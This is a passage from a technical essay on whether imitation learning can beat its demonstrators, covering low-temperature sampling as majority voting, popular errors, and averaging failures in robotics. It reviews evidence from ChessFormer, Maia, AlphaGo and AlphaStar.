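The clone with a memory scores the average of its demonstrators in both rows because a perfect clone that sees everything that has happened so far reproduces the recorded mix of whole episodes. If we treat each episode as a single action, the earlier proof applies. The same holds for a clone without a memory if the current situation contains everything that affects what comes next, including later rewards. The cart's position does, so the perfect copy of the three drivers averages 60. The score of ¼ was possible only because the payoff depended on whether the clone's first choice had been right, and the clone couldn't see that.

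The chess models are closer to the clone with a memory, because their input includes every move so far. Zhang and colleagues also plotted a model's internal states and found that these capture something about who the two players are. But the argument about whole episodes doesn't strictly apply to the chess models, because in the test they play against a chess program rather than the people in the data.

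Robotics has a simpler version of the left-left, right-right case. If half of the demonstrators steer left around a pillar and half steer right, a model that outputs the mean steering angle drives into the pillar. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for machines that act in the physical world, treats this averaging of distinct strategies as a separate error from a poor fit and from drifting into situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

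### What each way past the limit gives up

Every method that beats the best demonstrator has to break at least one premise. The main ones break them as follows:

| Premise | What gives it up |
|---|---|
| Only situations and actions | Estimating each demonstrator's skill from recordings with names; filtering or weighting by reward; asking for a high return; inferring the goal from a ranking; imitating one's own best attempts |
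| A perfect fit in familiar situations | Students that fail to pick up their teachers' errors; combining several people's knowledge to answer a question that none of them could |
| Sampling from the learned distribution | Choosing the most likely action, also called low-temperature sampling |
| Equal shares in every situation | Learning from specialists who mostly record what they are good at |
| One decision at a time | Stitching, which joins good parts of different runs |

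Some methods break two premises at once. Stitching on purpose, for instance, usually takes recorded rewards as well as a task with several steps.

Without one of the premises, the clone is no longer guaranteed to match the demonstrators' average, and it may do worse. If the demonstrators go the wrong way 60% of the time at some junction, a clone that samples actions at the same rates is right 40% of the time there, and one that always takes the most likely action is never right. A poor fit to the demonstrations usually lowers performance too. *Physical AI* warns that a low error on the recorded actions doesn't guarantee success when the policy runs by itself, since a robot may reach states that no demonstration covers.

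### Who asserts a ceiling

Recent papers often state the limit as fact. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) says that imitation learning "cannot surpass demonstrator performance". *FORCE* (2026), a paper on robot control, calls the limit the "imitation ceiling". Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe performance as "inherently bounded" by the quality of the demonstrations unless the learner gets a correcting signal. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025) consider exploring the environment essential for outperforming the expert.

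Each of these papers uses the statement to help motivate a method in which the learner tries things out for itself. The fact that such methods can work is good evidence that new trials are enough to beat a demonstrator, but not that they are necessary. When the demonstrator's mistakes are random, a learner can do better without new trials.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applies the claim to language models. It describes models that replicate human reasoning as "inherently capped" by the human examples, which also keep them from finding better, less human ways to reason. The training stage that produced DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero therefore used no human reasoning examples, only rewards for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Because this large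 gain came from reinforcement learning, it can't show where a pure imitator would have stopped improving. Beating the average competitor also doesn't mean beating the people whose worked solutions an imitator would have learned from.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more careful case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but say that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence on many important topics. They argue that good human data is running out, and that existing data can't contain new theorems and scientific breakthroughs that lie beyond current human understanding. They add that a model that copies human thought also copies its mistakes. A model trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have approached a physical problem in Newtonian terms, and getting beyond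 those terms took experiments.

The shortage of data is the weakest of these arguments for a ceiling, because it limits how much a model can learn from people but doesn't show that the model must stay below them. Inherited mistakes are a much more serious problem. If everyone in the data believes the same false thing, that belief gets the most probability in the average distribution, so choosing the most likely answer doesn't remove it. Silver and Sutton's remedy is to learn from experience. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

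### Who denies it

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) uses a simple model of people answering questions to argue that an imitator can beat its teachers. In a special case of the model, it cannot. If a single person records everything they have observed, and the computer generalizes from it in the same way as the person does, the computer gives that person's answer to every question, right or wrong. If the person records only part of what they know, the computer can be expected to do worse than the person on the rest.

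Cunningham then finds five ways for the computer to come out ahead:

- Noise. Suppose two people guess that a 100-kilogram crate weighs 90 and 110 kilograms. A model that samples one of their answers is always off by ten, and a model that gives the mean is exactly right. The gain comes from answering with an average where Proposition 1 has the imitator draw one answer at random.
- Specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question about insects will answer like an entomologist. By the same logic it answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. Cunningham conjectures that if everyone wrote about everything, the model would learn an average of their beliefs and do worse than each of them on their own subject.
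- Interpolation. A model can put together facts that no single person has, as when it translates between two languages that no one person speaks.
- Priors. The computer may generalize from the same records in a better way than people do.
- Tacit knowledge. People recognize a persuasive text more easily than they write one. A model that has learned their judgments can search for a text that they would rate highly.

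Cunningham called the evidence unclear, partly because many benchmarks treat human answers as correct. A model that labeled pictures more accurately than people did would lose marks wherever its labels differed from theirs.

Part of the disagreement with Silver and Sutton is about the word "superhuman". Cunningham distinguishes four grades: a smaller error than people make on average, a smaller error than their pooled answer, a smaller overall error than the best single person, and a smaller error than whoever is best on each question. Proposition 1 concerns the third. Cunningham thinks that removing noise and combining specialists can easily achieve the first three, but that the fourth takes interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. The new theorems that Silver and Sutton mention fall under the fourth, since nobody yet has the answer. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction,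 saying that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

The most serious case against the argument concerns priors. Imagine a language model whose training data includes many astronomical records, with a pattern that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, the model should answer as a person would. If asked to complete a sentence reporting where observers saw Venus that day, it might follow the pattern and be more accurate than any person. Human data includes measurements as well as opinions, so in a sense the model learns from the world as well as from people. Cunningham presents this as a hypothetical and knew of no clear example. If it works, Silver and Sutton's claim that existing data can't contain new discoveries is too strong, because the data can contain the evidence for a discovery that nobody has made.

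There is a related dispute about whether systems that learn from human ratings can outperform people. Silver and Sutton write of an "impenetrable ceiling" for systems that learn from people's judgments of an answer made before anyone sees its consequences, because such a system can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. Cunningham counts ratings among the ways past human performance, and cites a system trained on them whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He notes that the comparison may be unfair, because the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters rewarded. Both views can be right, because ratings move the limit from what people can do to what they can recognize as good, which is often higher.

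Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, think that the contrast between weak imitation and creative reinforcement learning is mistaken. The imitation loss raises the probability of whatever is in the demonstrations, whether they came from a person, a long search or a stronger model. The imitator is limited by what the demonstrations cover. Proposition 1 still holds, but the demonstrator can be the search or the stronger model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, smaller models that learned from the large model's output did better at reasoning than their original versions.

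Reinforcement learning has a matching weakness in their account. Developers of language models often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight $\beta$. Under the ideal solution, a rare answer $a$ overtakes a common answer $b$ only if

$$\frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta} > \log\frac{p_0(b)}{p_0(a)}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability and $R$ the reward. If the better answer starts out a thousand times rarer and earns one point more, $\beta$ has to be below about 0.145. With a heavier penalty, training mostly shifts probability among answers that the model already gave fairly often. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on training language models by reinforcement learning, makes a similar point in a chapter title: "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

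## Removing errors by choosing the most likely action

A clone that has learned its demonstrators' average distribution can always take the most likely action, or merely favor it, instead of sampling from that distribution. Proposition 1, which limits a perfect clone to its demonstrators' average, applies only to a clone that samples. Choosing the most likely action can lift the clone above its best demonstrator without scores, names or new trials, provided that in most situations no single error is more common than the right action.

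### Temperature

Developers use a setting called the temperature, $T$, to control how strongly a model favors its likeliest actions. The usual rule raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(a|s) = \frac{p(a|s)^{1/T}}{\sum_{b} p(b|s)^{1/T}}$$

Changing the temperature changes how far apart the actions' probabilities are but keeps their order. At $T = 1$, the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$, the rule squares them, so an action that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. As $T$ approaches 0, the most likely action gets all the probability, and if several actions tie for most likely, they share it equally.

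Suppose the best move in a chess position has a probability of 30%, and ten errors have 7% each. A clone that samples finds the best move 30% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ the best move gets

$$\frac{0.30^2}{0.30^2 + 10 \times 0.07^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.139} \approx 65\%$$

At $T = 0.25$, the clone plays the best move 97% of the time, and as $T$ approaches 0, that share approaches 100%. At $T = 1$, the errors together are more than twice as likely as the best move, but they are spread over ten moves, each much less likely than the best one.

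Zhang and colleagues use a different formula in their proofs, giving each action a probability proportional to $e^{p/T}$. This applies the softmax function to the original probabilities themselves, whereas the usual rule applies it to their logarithms. In the chess position, their formula gives the best move a probability of only 11% at $T = 1$, and 65% when $T$ falls to about 0.08. The two formulas agree as $T$ approaches 0, and the theorems depend only on that limit.

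### When the most likely action beats every demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues prove, as Proposition 2, that a clone scores higher on average than every demonstrator at or below some temperature if and only if a clone that always takes the most likely action does too. The proof uses continuity. As the temperature falls, the clone's action probabilities approach those of the clone that always takes the most likely action, and so does its average reward. The proposition doesn't establish whether the most likely action is a good one, but the next two propositions describe cases in which it is.

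Proposition 3 concerns the demonstrator mentioned earlier, who picks at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise picks the best action. With $n$ actions, one of them best, the demonstrator picks the best action with probability $\rho/n + (1-\rho)$ and each other action with probability $\rho/n$. The chess position above fits this description, with $n = 11$ and $\rho = 0.77$. Random picks give each move a 7% chance, and the best move gets another 23%. The best action is always more likely than any other by $1-\rho$, so it remains the most likely unless the demonstrator picks at random every time. With unlimited data, an imitator that always takes the most likely action can therefore learn to play flawlessly even from a demonstrator with $\rho = 0.99$, who finds the best of 11 moves only 10% of the time.

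In Proposition 4 there are $k$ demonstrators and $k$ kinds of situation. Each demonstrator is perfect in one kind and picks at random in the others. With five demonstrators and ten actions, the average distribution gives the right action

$$\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{1}{10} = 28\%$$

and each wrong action 8%. If all five kinds of situation are equally common, each demonstrator is right 28% of the time, and so is a clone that samples. A clone that takes the most likely action is always right. The test has to include at least two kinds of situation, because otherwise one demonstrator could already be perfect and leave nothing to beat.

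The clone picks the specialist's answer here because the other four spread their guesses evenly. If they instead shared a misconception, each might give the same wrong answer 40% of the time and spread the rest of their guesses evenly over the other nine actions. The wrong answer would then have a probability of 32% and the right one about 25%, so the clone would choose the wrong answer.

### The link to voting

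Taking the most likely action amounts to a vote in which each recording of the situation counts once. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a beginner who plays chess in an auditorium full of weak players shouting out moves. The beginner plays the loudest suggestion. Although each weak player sometimes blunders, the beginner does so only when many of them make the same mistake.

Each recorded action counts as a separate vote, even when one person made many of them, and this can change which action wins. Adapting another of their examples, suppose that going straight is right, and that one demonstrator goes left 50% of the time, straight 40% and right 10%, while a second goes right 50%, straight 40% and left 10%. If each demonstrator cast a single vote for their most frequent action, straight would get no votes. In the average distribution, however, straight has 40% and each side has 30%,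 so the clone goes straight. Cloning either demonstrator alone and lowering the temperature would produce a policy that is always wrong.

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result about such votes, his jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options, and each member is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101.

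Chess players choose among many moves, and weak ones may find the best move less than half the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extend the theorem to any number of options. They show that the option with the most votes becomes more likely to be correct as the group grows, provided that each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other option. In one example, each voter has a 35% chance of choosing the correct option, a 20% chance of choosing one wrong option, and a 15% chance of choosing each of three others. The correct option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51, and 97% with 101.

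When the correct option leads only narrowly, it takes far more votes to identify it reliably. If each voter has a 21% chance of choosing the correct option and chances of 20%, 20%, 20% and 19% of choosing the other four, as in List and Goodin's example, the correct option wins only 31% of the time even with 301 voters. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming unlimited data. A real clone learns from a limited number of recordings, so in a rare situation the most common recorded action may be an error by chance. The demonstrator with $\rho = 0.99$ would therefore be useless for training a clone in practice.

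Abreu and colleagues tested the voting effect by training a small language model on statements from their simulated experts. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and erred independently on the rest, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. When its answers were sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

### Popular errors

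Now suppose that a tempting blunder has a probability of 40%, the best move 35%, and five other moves 5% each. At $T = 0.5$ the best move rises to 42%, because the five other moves lose most of their probability and the best move gains part of it. But the blunder rises to 54%, and its probability approaches 100% as the temperature falls toward zero.

| Temperature | Best move, when errors are scattered | Best move, when one blunder is popular | Popular blunder |
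|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 21% | 79% |
| Limit at 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature removes errors that are less common than the right action but amplifies an error that is more common. If all these recordings came from one player, who finds the best move 35% of the time, the clone would outperform that player at $T = 0.5$ and fail completely near $T = 0$. Proposition 2 doesn't cover this gain because it concerns only gains that persist as $T$ approaches 0.

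The best temperature therefore depends on how common popular errors are. If half of all positions are like the first example and half like the second, sampling finds the best move about 33% of the time, always taking the most likely move finds it 50% of the time, and $T = 0.5$ finds it 53% of the time. If popular errors occur in only a third of positions, always taking the most likely move finds the best move 67% of the time, compared with 57% for $T = 0.5$.

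Jury theorems face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that voters who don't influence each other can still be statistically dependent. They may share evidence, concepts or methods, and if these mislead one voter, they probably mislead the others too. In a version of the theorem that allows for this, the majority of even an enormous group is right only as often as the circumstances are not misleading (with neutral circumstances counting half). For example, suppose players choosing between two moves are right 70% of the time in four positions out of five, and 30% of the time in the fifth, which is misleading. Each player is right 62% of the time overall. The majority of a huge group is right about 80% of the time, because it is almost always right in the ordinary positions and almost always wrong in the misleading ones.

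A clone can't escape this by examining the recordings more closely. A popular blunder and a best move that most players know can produce exactly the same recorded actions. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, work out a condition under which the two can't be confused. Suppose the demonstrator follows a fixed correct policy except for a share $\eta$ of noise, and no single action gets more than a fraction $m$ of that noise. The correct action then has a probability of at least $1-\eta$, and any error at most $\eta m$. The correct action is sure to lead if

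$$\eta(1+m) < 1$$

If all the noise may fall on one wrong action, $m$ is 1 and the demonstrator has to be right more than half the time. If no wrong action gets more than a tenth of the noise, $m$ is 0.1 and up to about 90% of the actions can be noise. Someone has to know or assume a value for $m$, since it can't be inferred from the actions alone.

### Slips in long tasks

Even occasional slips can ruin a set of demonstrations when the task is long. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations a clone needs to match the demonstrator's error-free policy grows exponentially with the number of steps $H$, roughly as $1/(1-\eta)^H$, where $\eta$ is the chance of a slip at each step. This holds even if the learner knows exactly how the slips are generated. With a 10% chance of a slip at each step, only about one 50-step demonstration in 194 is free of slips.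 If the demonstrator can't recover from a slip, the other 193 contain little information about the later steps of the correct path.

The number grows much more slowly if the learner can act and ask the noisy demonstrator what to do in each situation it reaches. Sriraman and colleagues tested this with a small model that had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out the intermediate steps. Its teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each step and wrote nonsense after the first error. A student trained only on recordings of the teacher learned nothing, but one that wrote out its own most likely steps, and learned from what the teacher would have written at each step, reached perfect accuracy.

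They also made a language model into a bad teacher by raising its temperature. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model was right 60% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 4. One version of their method still taught a smaller model to solve some of the problems from the temperature-4 teacher's answers. This can work because raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the teacher's options from most to least likely. However, the students could put questions to the teacher, which plain behavioral cloning doesn't allow.

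### The most likely action and the average action

Chess moves come from a list, so a model can give each one a probability. A steering angle can take any value, and two drivers may never record exactly the same one. Many clones for such tasks output a single number or set of numbers, and training minimizes the squared distance to the recorded action:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

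A model trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average of the recorded actions in each situation. This is still behavioral cloning as defined earlier, but with the model restricted to a single bell curve that has the same spread in every direction. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) notes that maximizing the probability of the recorded actions under this restriction leads to squared error.

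The average action can also beat every demonstrator, as in Cunningham's example of the crate, where the mean of two wrong guesses was exactly right. When the reward is a concave function of the action, as when the penalty is the squared distance from the correct steering angle, the average action earns at least as much as the demonstrators do on average:

$$r(s, \mathbb{E}[a]) \ge \mathbb{E}[r(s, a)]$$

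The average is right only if the errors cancel. If every driver steers two degrees too far, so does the clone. Lopsided errors also distort the average more than they distort the most likely action. If four drivers correctly steer 10 degrees and a fifth steers −40, the average is 0, but the most common angle is still 10.

Averaging the demonstrated actions fails badly when the middle is worse than either side, as with the pillar in the previous section. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in between. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left and half went right, and an ordinary clone pushed the block straight ahead into the obstacle, an error that appeared in none of the demonstrations. A clone that takes the most likely action would go left or right, and either route would work.

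A low training error does not prevent this. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the smallest achievable squared error into the variation within each way of doing the task and the variation between the ways. If the drivers pass the pillar at about 20 degrees or about −20, equally often and with a standard deviation of 2 degrees on each side, the two parts are 4 and 400. The clone that drives into the pillar has an error of 404, the lowest possible for a policy that outputs a single fixed angle there.

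Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, tested when this matters in a simple simulated task with an obstacle. When the demonstrations included two ways around it, models that sampled one way succeeded 72 percentage points more often than an averaging model. (The averaging model minimized absolute error, which strictly gives a median.) There was almost no gap when the demonstrations included only one way around, or when the path between the two ways also reached the goal. The pattern did not recur in Yang's other tasks. In one of those, a squared-error clone went from never succeeding to always succeeding when it chose a new action every two steps instead of every ten, possibly because once the robot has drifted slightly to one side, most of the recordings from that spot continue on that side, and so does their average.

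Real tasks may contain few such forks. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared driving models on three road sections where a side road might cause them to swerve. The squared-error model had a swerve rate of 89%, compared with 44% for a model that chose among separate steering classes. But less swerving didn't lead to fewer human interventions over the whole drive, which the paper attributes to how little of the route had forks.

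In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) used 28 robotics benchmarks to compare squared-error clones with models that generate a whole distribution of actions. When both used the same network designs, they did about equally well on most tasks, and the gaps appeared mainly on tasks that required high precision. Pan and colleagues also had a model that normally samples its actions execute the mean of 64 samples instead. Success fell only from 97% to 95% when pushing a T-shaped block and from 80% to 76% when hanging up a tool. If the model had learned several distinct ways of acting in the same situation, averaging them should have done much more damage. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) looked for situations in the demonstrations that had several distinct actions, and found few in the standard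 simulation benchmarks. Good results for averaging on those benchmarks therefore don't show that it is safe where demonstrators do act in distinct ways.

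## Experiments on models trained on human games

Chess is a convenient way to test whether choosing the most likely action removes real human errors, because millions of recorded games exist, nearly every player has a rating, and an engine can grade any move. The result is hard to predict, since weak players might each make different mistakes or might all make the same ones, which choosing the most likely move would not remove.

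### Models that saw only weak players

Zhang and colleagues trained models called ChessFormer on games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. Each is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, with 50 million parameters. It learns to predict how the written record of a game continues, and never gets the rules, the board, the players' ratings or a reward. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish to get its own rating, at temperatures between 0.001 and 1.5.

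At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reach a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives a rating of about 1450 for the 1000 model. The 1500 model doesn't exceed its rating cap.

Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93%, so the 1000 model's gain is large. Its final level is modest, though, at close to the average for Lichess players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports an average Lichess rating of 1525, with 5% of people below 1000, so the model learned from roughly the weakest twentieth of players.

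### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues also examined single moves. They took 100 games that the 1000 model played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish's level 1, with about 38 moves per game. In every position they drew 100 alternative moves at temperature 1, and they used Stockfish's evaluation to estimate the probability of winning after each move. The gain from lowering the temperature to $T$ in position $x$ is then

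$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f_T(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f_1(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]$$

where $f_T$ is the model at temperature $T$ and $r$ is the estimated probability of winning after move $y$.

| Temperature | Average win probability | Plays engine's top move | Plays one of its top three | Plays one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
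| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain at the lowest temperature is 2.15 percentage points. In most positions the temperature makes little difference, but in some the gain is more than 5 points. This fits the way amateurs often lose, by playing reasonably until one bad move decides the game. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned a black rook to the queen, and only one rook move avoids a heavy loss of material. As the temperature falls, the model settles on that move. In another, Black's queen can take a rook or a bishop, but either capture loses the queen on the next move. At a low temperature the model takes a pawn with check instead.

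One can't simply add these gains up over a game (38 moves at 2.15 points each would come to 82 points), because Stockfish's evaluations are based on competent play from then on, and these players may soon blunder again. Even near temperature 0, the model plays Stockfish's top move in only three positions out of ten. Its average chance of winning stays below 50%, as one would expect against an opponent rated 1550.

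The comparison with voting is also less exact than the theory suggests. Most positions after move 16 occur only once in the data, so the model can't count the moves that different players chose there. It has to estimate what many weak players would do from what they did in similar positions, and its estimates contain errors. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 probably improves play partly by removing the model's errors rather than the players', so only the comparison with the rating cap shows that the model outperformed the players it learned from.

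### Why the 1500 model stayed at its cap

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model's data was not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, so removing those mistakes yields play at about the 1500 level. They doubt that a player rated 1500 resembles a player rated 2000 in the same way.

They support this with a measure of how much players' moves vary. If $p(y|x)$ is the share of players who choose move $y$ in position $x$, and there are $n$ legal moves, the normalized entropy is

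$$\frac{-\sum_y p(y|x) \log_2 p(y|x)}{\log_2 n}$$

The measure of move diversity is 0 if everyone plays the same move in a position and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The researchers sampled a million games from each dataset and averaged the measure over the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per dataset. The average was highest for the dataset with a rating cap of 1000, lower for 1300 and lowest for 1500, as the explanation predicts.

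I find this suggestive but weak. Positions that occur more than 100 times come mostly from openings, where players may vary their moves only because several are good. The measure also doesn't show whether the most popular move is right. In the earlier example of a popular blunder, the entropy is 2.14 bits whether the 40% move is the blunder or the best move, but a low temperature makes play much worse if it is the blunder and much better if it is the best move.

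The three models also finish at about the same rating, which suggests a different explanation. A network of this size that reads only the text of a game might not get past about 1500, whoever it copies. Training the same network on much stronger players would help distinguish between the two explanations.

A simulation in the same paper tests diversity more directly, because it varies how much the teachers disagree. The task is to sort lists of 100 random numbers into ten classes, and a fixed linear rule $W^*$ determines the correct class. Each of five simulated experts uses a distorted copy of the rule,

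$$W = W^* + \xi$$

where every entry of $\xi$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear model then learns from 10,000 examples, each with a label from one randomly chosen expert. It beats the best expert when $\sigma$ is large and the temperature is low. Each expert applies the same wrong rule every time, so these errors are systematic for any one expert. They can still cancel out because the experts' distortions are independent, which real players' misconceptions may not be.

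Zhang and colleagues also tried lower temperatures on SQuAD 2.0, a test in which language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They used models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters and scored the answers by exact match, by word overlap, and by asking another language model whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. Lower temperatures improved the scores, which shows that the temperature effect extends beyond chess. But they didn't compare the models with the people whose writing had trained them, so the result isn't evidence that the models outperformed those people.

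### Other explanations for the ratings

Illegal moves, time pressure and differences between rating systems could all affect the comparison between ChessFormer and its teachers. The paper's appendices contain proofs, more example positions and training details, but they don't address any of these factors.

ChessFormer can write an illegal move, or text that isn't a move at all, and it loses the game if five samples in a row fail. Lower temperatures probably make such failures rarer. Lichess doesn't let people make illegal moves, so these failures can only put the model at a disadvantage to the players it learned from. They might explain its poor results at high temperatures, but not how it beats people at low ones. Even at temperature 1, the effect may be small. If one sample in five were illegal, independently of the others, five in a row would fail about once in 3,000 moves. Near temperature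 0, the extra attempts hardly help because the model nearly always writes the same move again.

Time pressure is a more serious problem. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg say that each player typically has between 3 and 10 minutes for a whole Lichess game. People hurry, and some run out of time in winning positions, so their ratings partly reflect how they handle the clock. The clock doesn't affect ChessFormer in this way. A perfect copy of a player's moves could therefore earn a higher rating than the player, even at temperature 1. This advantage can't explain why the rating rises as the temperature falls, but it could account for part of the 450 points. Hurried slips may also be the sort of scattered error that a low temperature removes, in which case the model is correcting haste more than lack of skill.

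The ratings may not be comparable, because the players' ratings come from games against people and ChessFormer's comes from games against Stockfish. The choice of opponents can make a large difference. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate Stockfish. Its rating was 2299 against other programs and 2895 in about 150 games against people. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* points out that people who challenge strong bots are probably unlike ordinary players. People also tend to resign lost positions, while a bot may play on and get lucky.

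That difference of almost 600 points is larger than ChessFormer's gain. But the rating against programs was the lower one, and if the same were true of ChessFormer, its games against Stockfish would understate its strength against people. The best check is another model trained to imitate weak players that was rated in games against people.

### Maia

Maia is such an imitator, and its results gave Zhang and colleagues the idea for their study. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group that developed Maia, wanted an engine that plays like a person at a given level. The group trained nine networks, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one band of 100 rating points, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Maia takes the board and the last 12 moves (six by each player) as input. It plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which is equivalent to a temperature of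 0, and doesn't search ahead.

The version trained on players rated in the 1100s was rated 1510 in rapid games on Lichess, at least 310 points above every player in its training data. CSSLab had excluded the fastest games and moves made with less than 30 seconds left, so the model didn't need the players' most rushed moves to outperform them. Its opponents include people, which also makes it less likely that ChessFormer's gain is an artifact of testing it against Stockfish.

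In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the 1100 version of Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They say that every version plays above the level of its training games. But the strongest version, which learned from players rated in the 1900s, was later rated below that range. Its Lichess rating was 1751 in rapid games and, according to a player's blog on the site, 1728 in slower, classical games.

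| Model | Ratings of the players it copied | Its own rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | up to 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | up to 1300 | about 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | up to 1500 | not above 1500 |
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1510 |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1751 (rapid), 1728 (classical) |

In both families the advantage disappears as the teachers get better. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 learned from players 800 points apart, but the models' rapid ratings are only 241 points apart, and they choose the same move in 65% of positions. If strong and weak players differ partly in how often they make scattered mistakes, removing those mistakes would bring their imitators closer in strength. Strong players also calculate several moves ahead, and a network that doesn't search may not find the moves they find that way. This could make Maia 1900 weaker than its teachers even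 if it avoids some of their mistakes.

Maia's predictions also show that human errors are far from random, although CSSLab had thought weak players might simply mix good moves with random blunders, which no model could predict. Each version best predicts players near its own level. Even when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. Since Maia plays the move it predicts, it would make the same blunder in those positions. In one example, Maia predicts a tempting but wrong pawn move for players rated below about 1500 but not for those rated higher.

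Most versions of Maia also predict moves best for players rated one band above their training data, which is a small sign that they resemble players stronger than the ones they learned from. The 1100 version, for example, does best on players rated in the 1200s, predicting 50.8% of their moves correctly. But good moves are easier to predict in general, which would produce some of this shift even if the models removed no errors.

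### Go and StarCraft

Imitators of strong players have done less well. AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind announced in 2016, started from a network trained on about 30 million positions from games by players ranked 6 dan or higher on an online server. The network correctly predicted 57% of their moves. DeepMind then improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original and 85% against Pachi, a program ranked at 2 amateur dan.

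These two results suggest that the original imitator was not much stronger than Pachi, and therefore much weaker than the players it learned from. This inference is rough, because two players' results against a third don't always show how they compare with each other. AlphaGo later beat professionals by combining imitation with reinforcement learning and a search through possible continuations.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, gives a clearer comparison. DeepMind first trained it to imitate recorded games of players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, and then refined it on games won by players rated above 6,200. The resulting imitator was rated 3,699, higher than 84% of players. It was therefore better than the weakest players in its data, but worse than about 16 of every 22 players who qualified for the data. A game of StarCraft takes thousands of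 actions, so small errors have many chances to lead the imitator into situations that the players it learned from never faced. After further training by reinforcement learning, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players.

### Copying an engine instead of people

Ruoss and colleagues trained chess models on the evaluations of a single strong teacher, Stockfish 16. For their ChessBench dataset, they took 10 million games and had Stockfish evaluate the legal moves, which gave 15 billion data points. The models learned to predict these evaluations and then play the move with the best predicted value. The data therefore includes the teacher's evaluations of the alternatives as well as the chosen moves.

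Stockfish's labels don't contain the scattered mistakes of thousands of people, so a vote would remove few errors. If the engine misjudges a type of position, it will tend to do so in the same way throughout the data. The models are still weaker than Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy of it is still out of reach.

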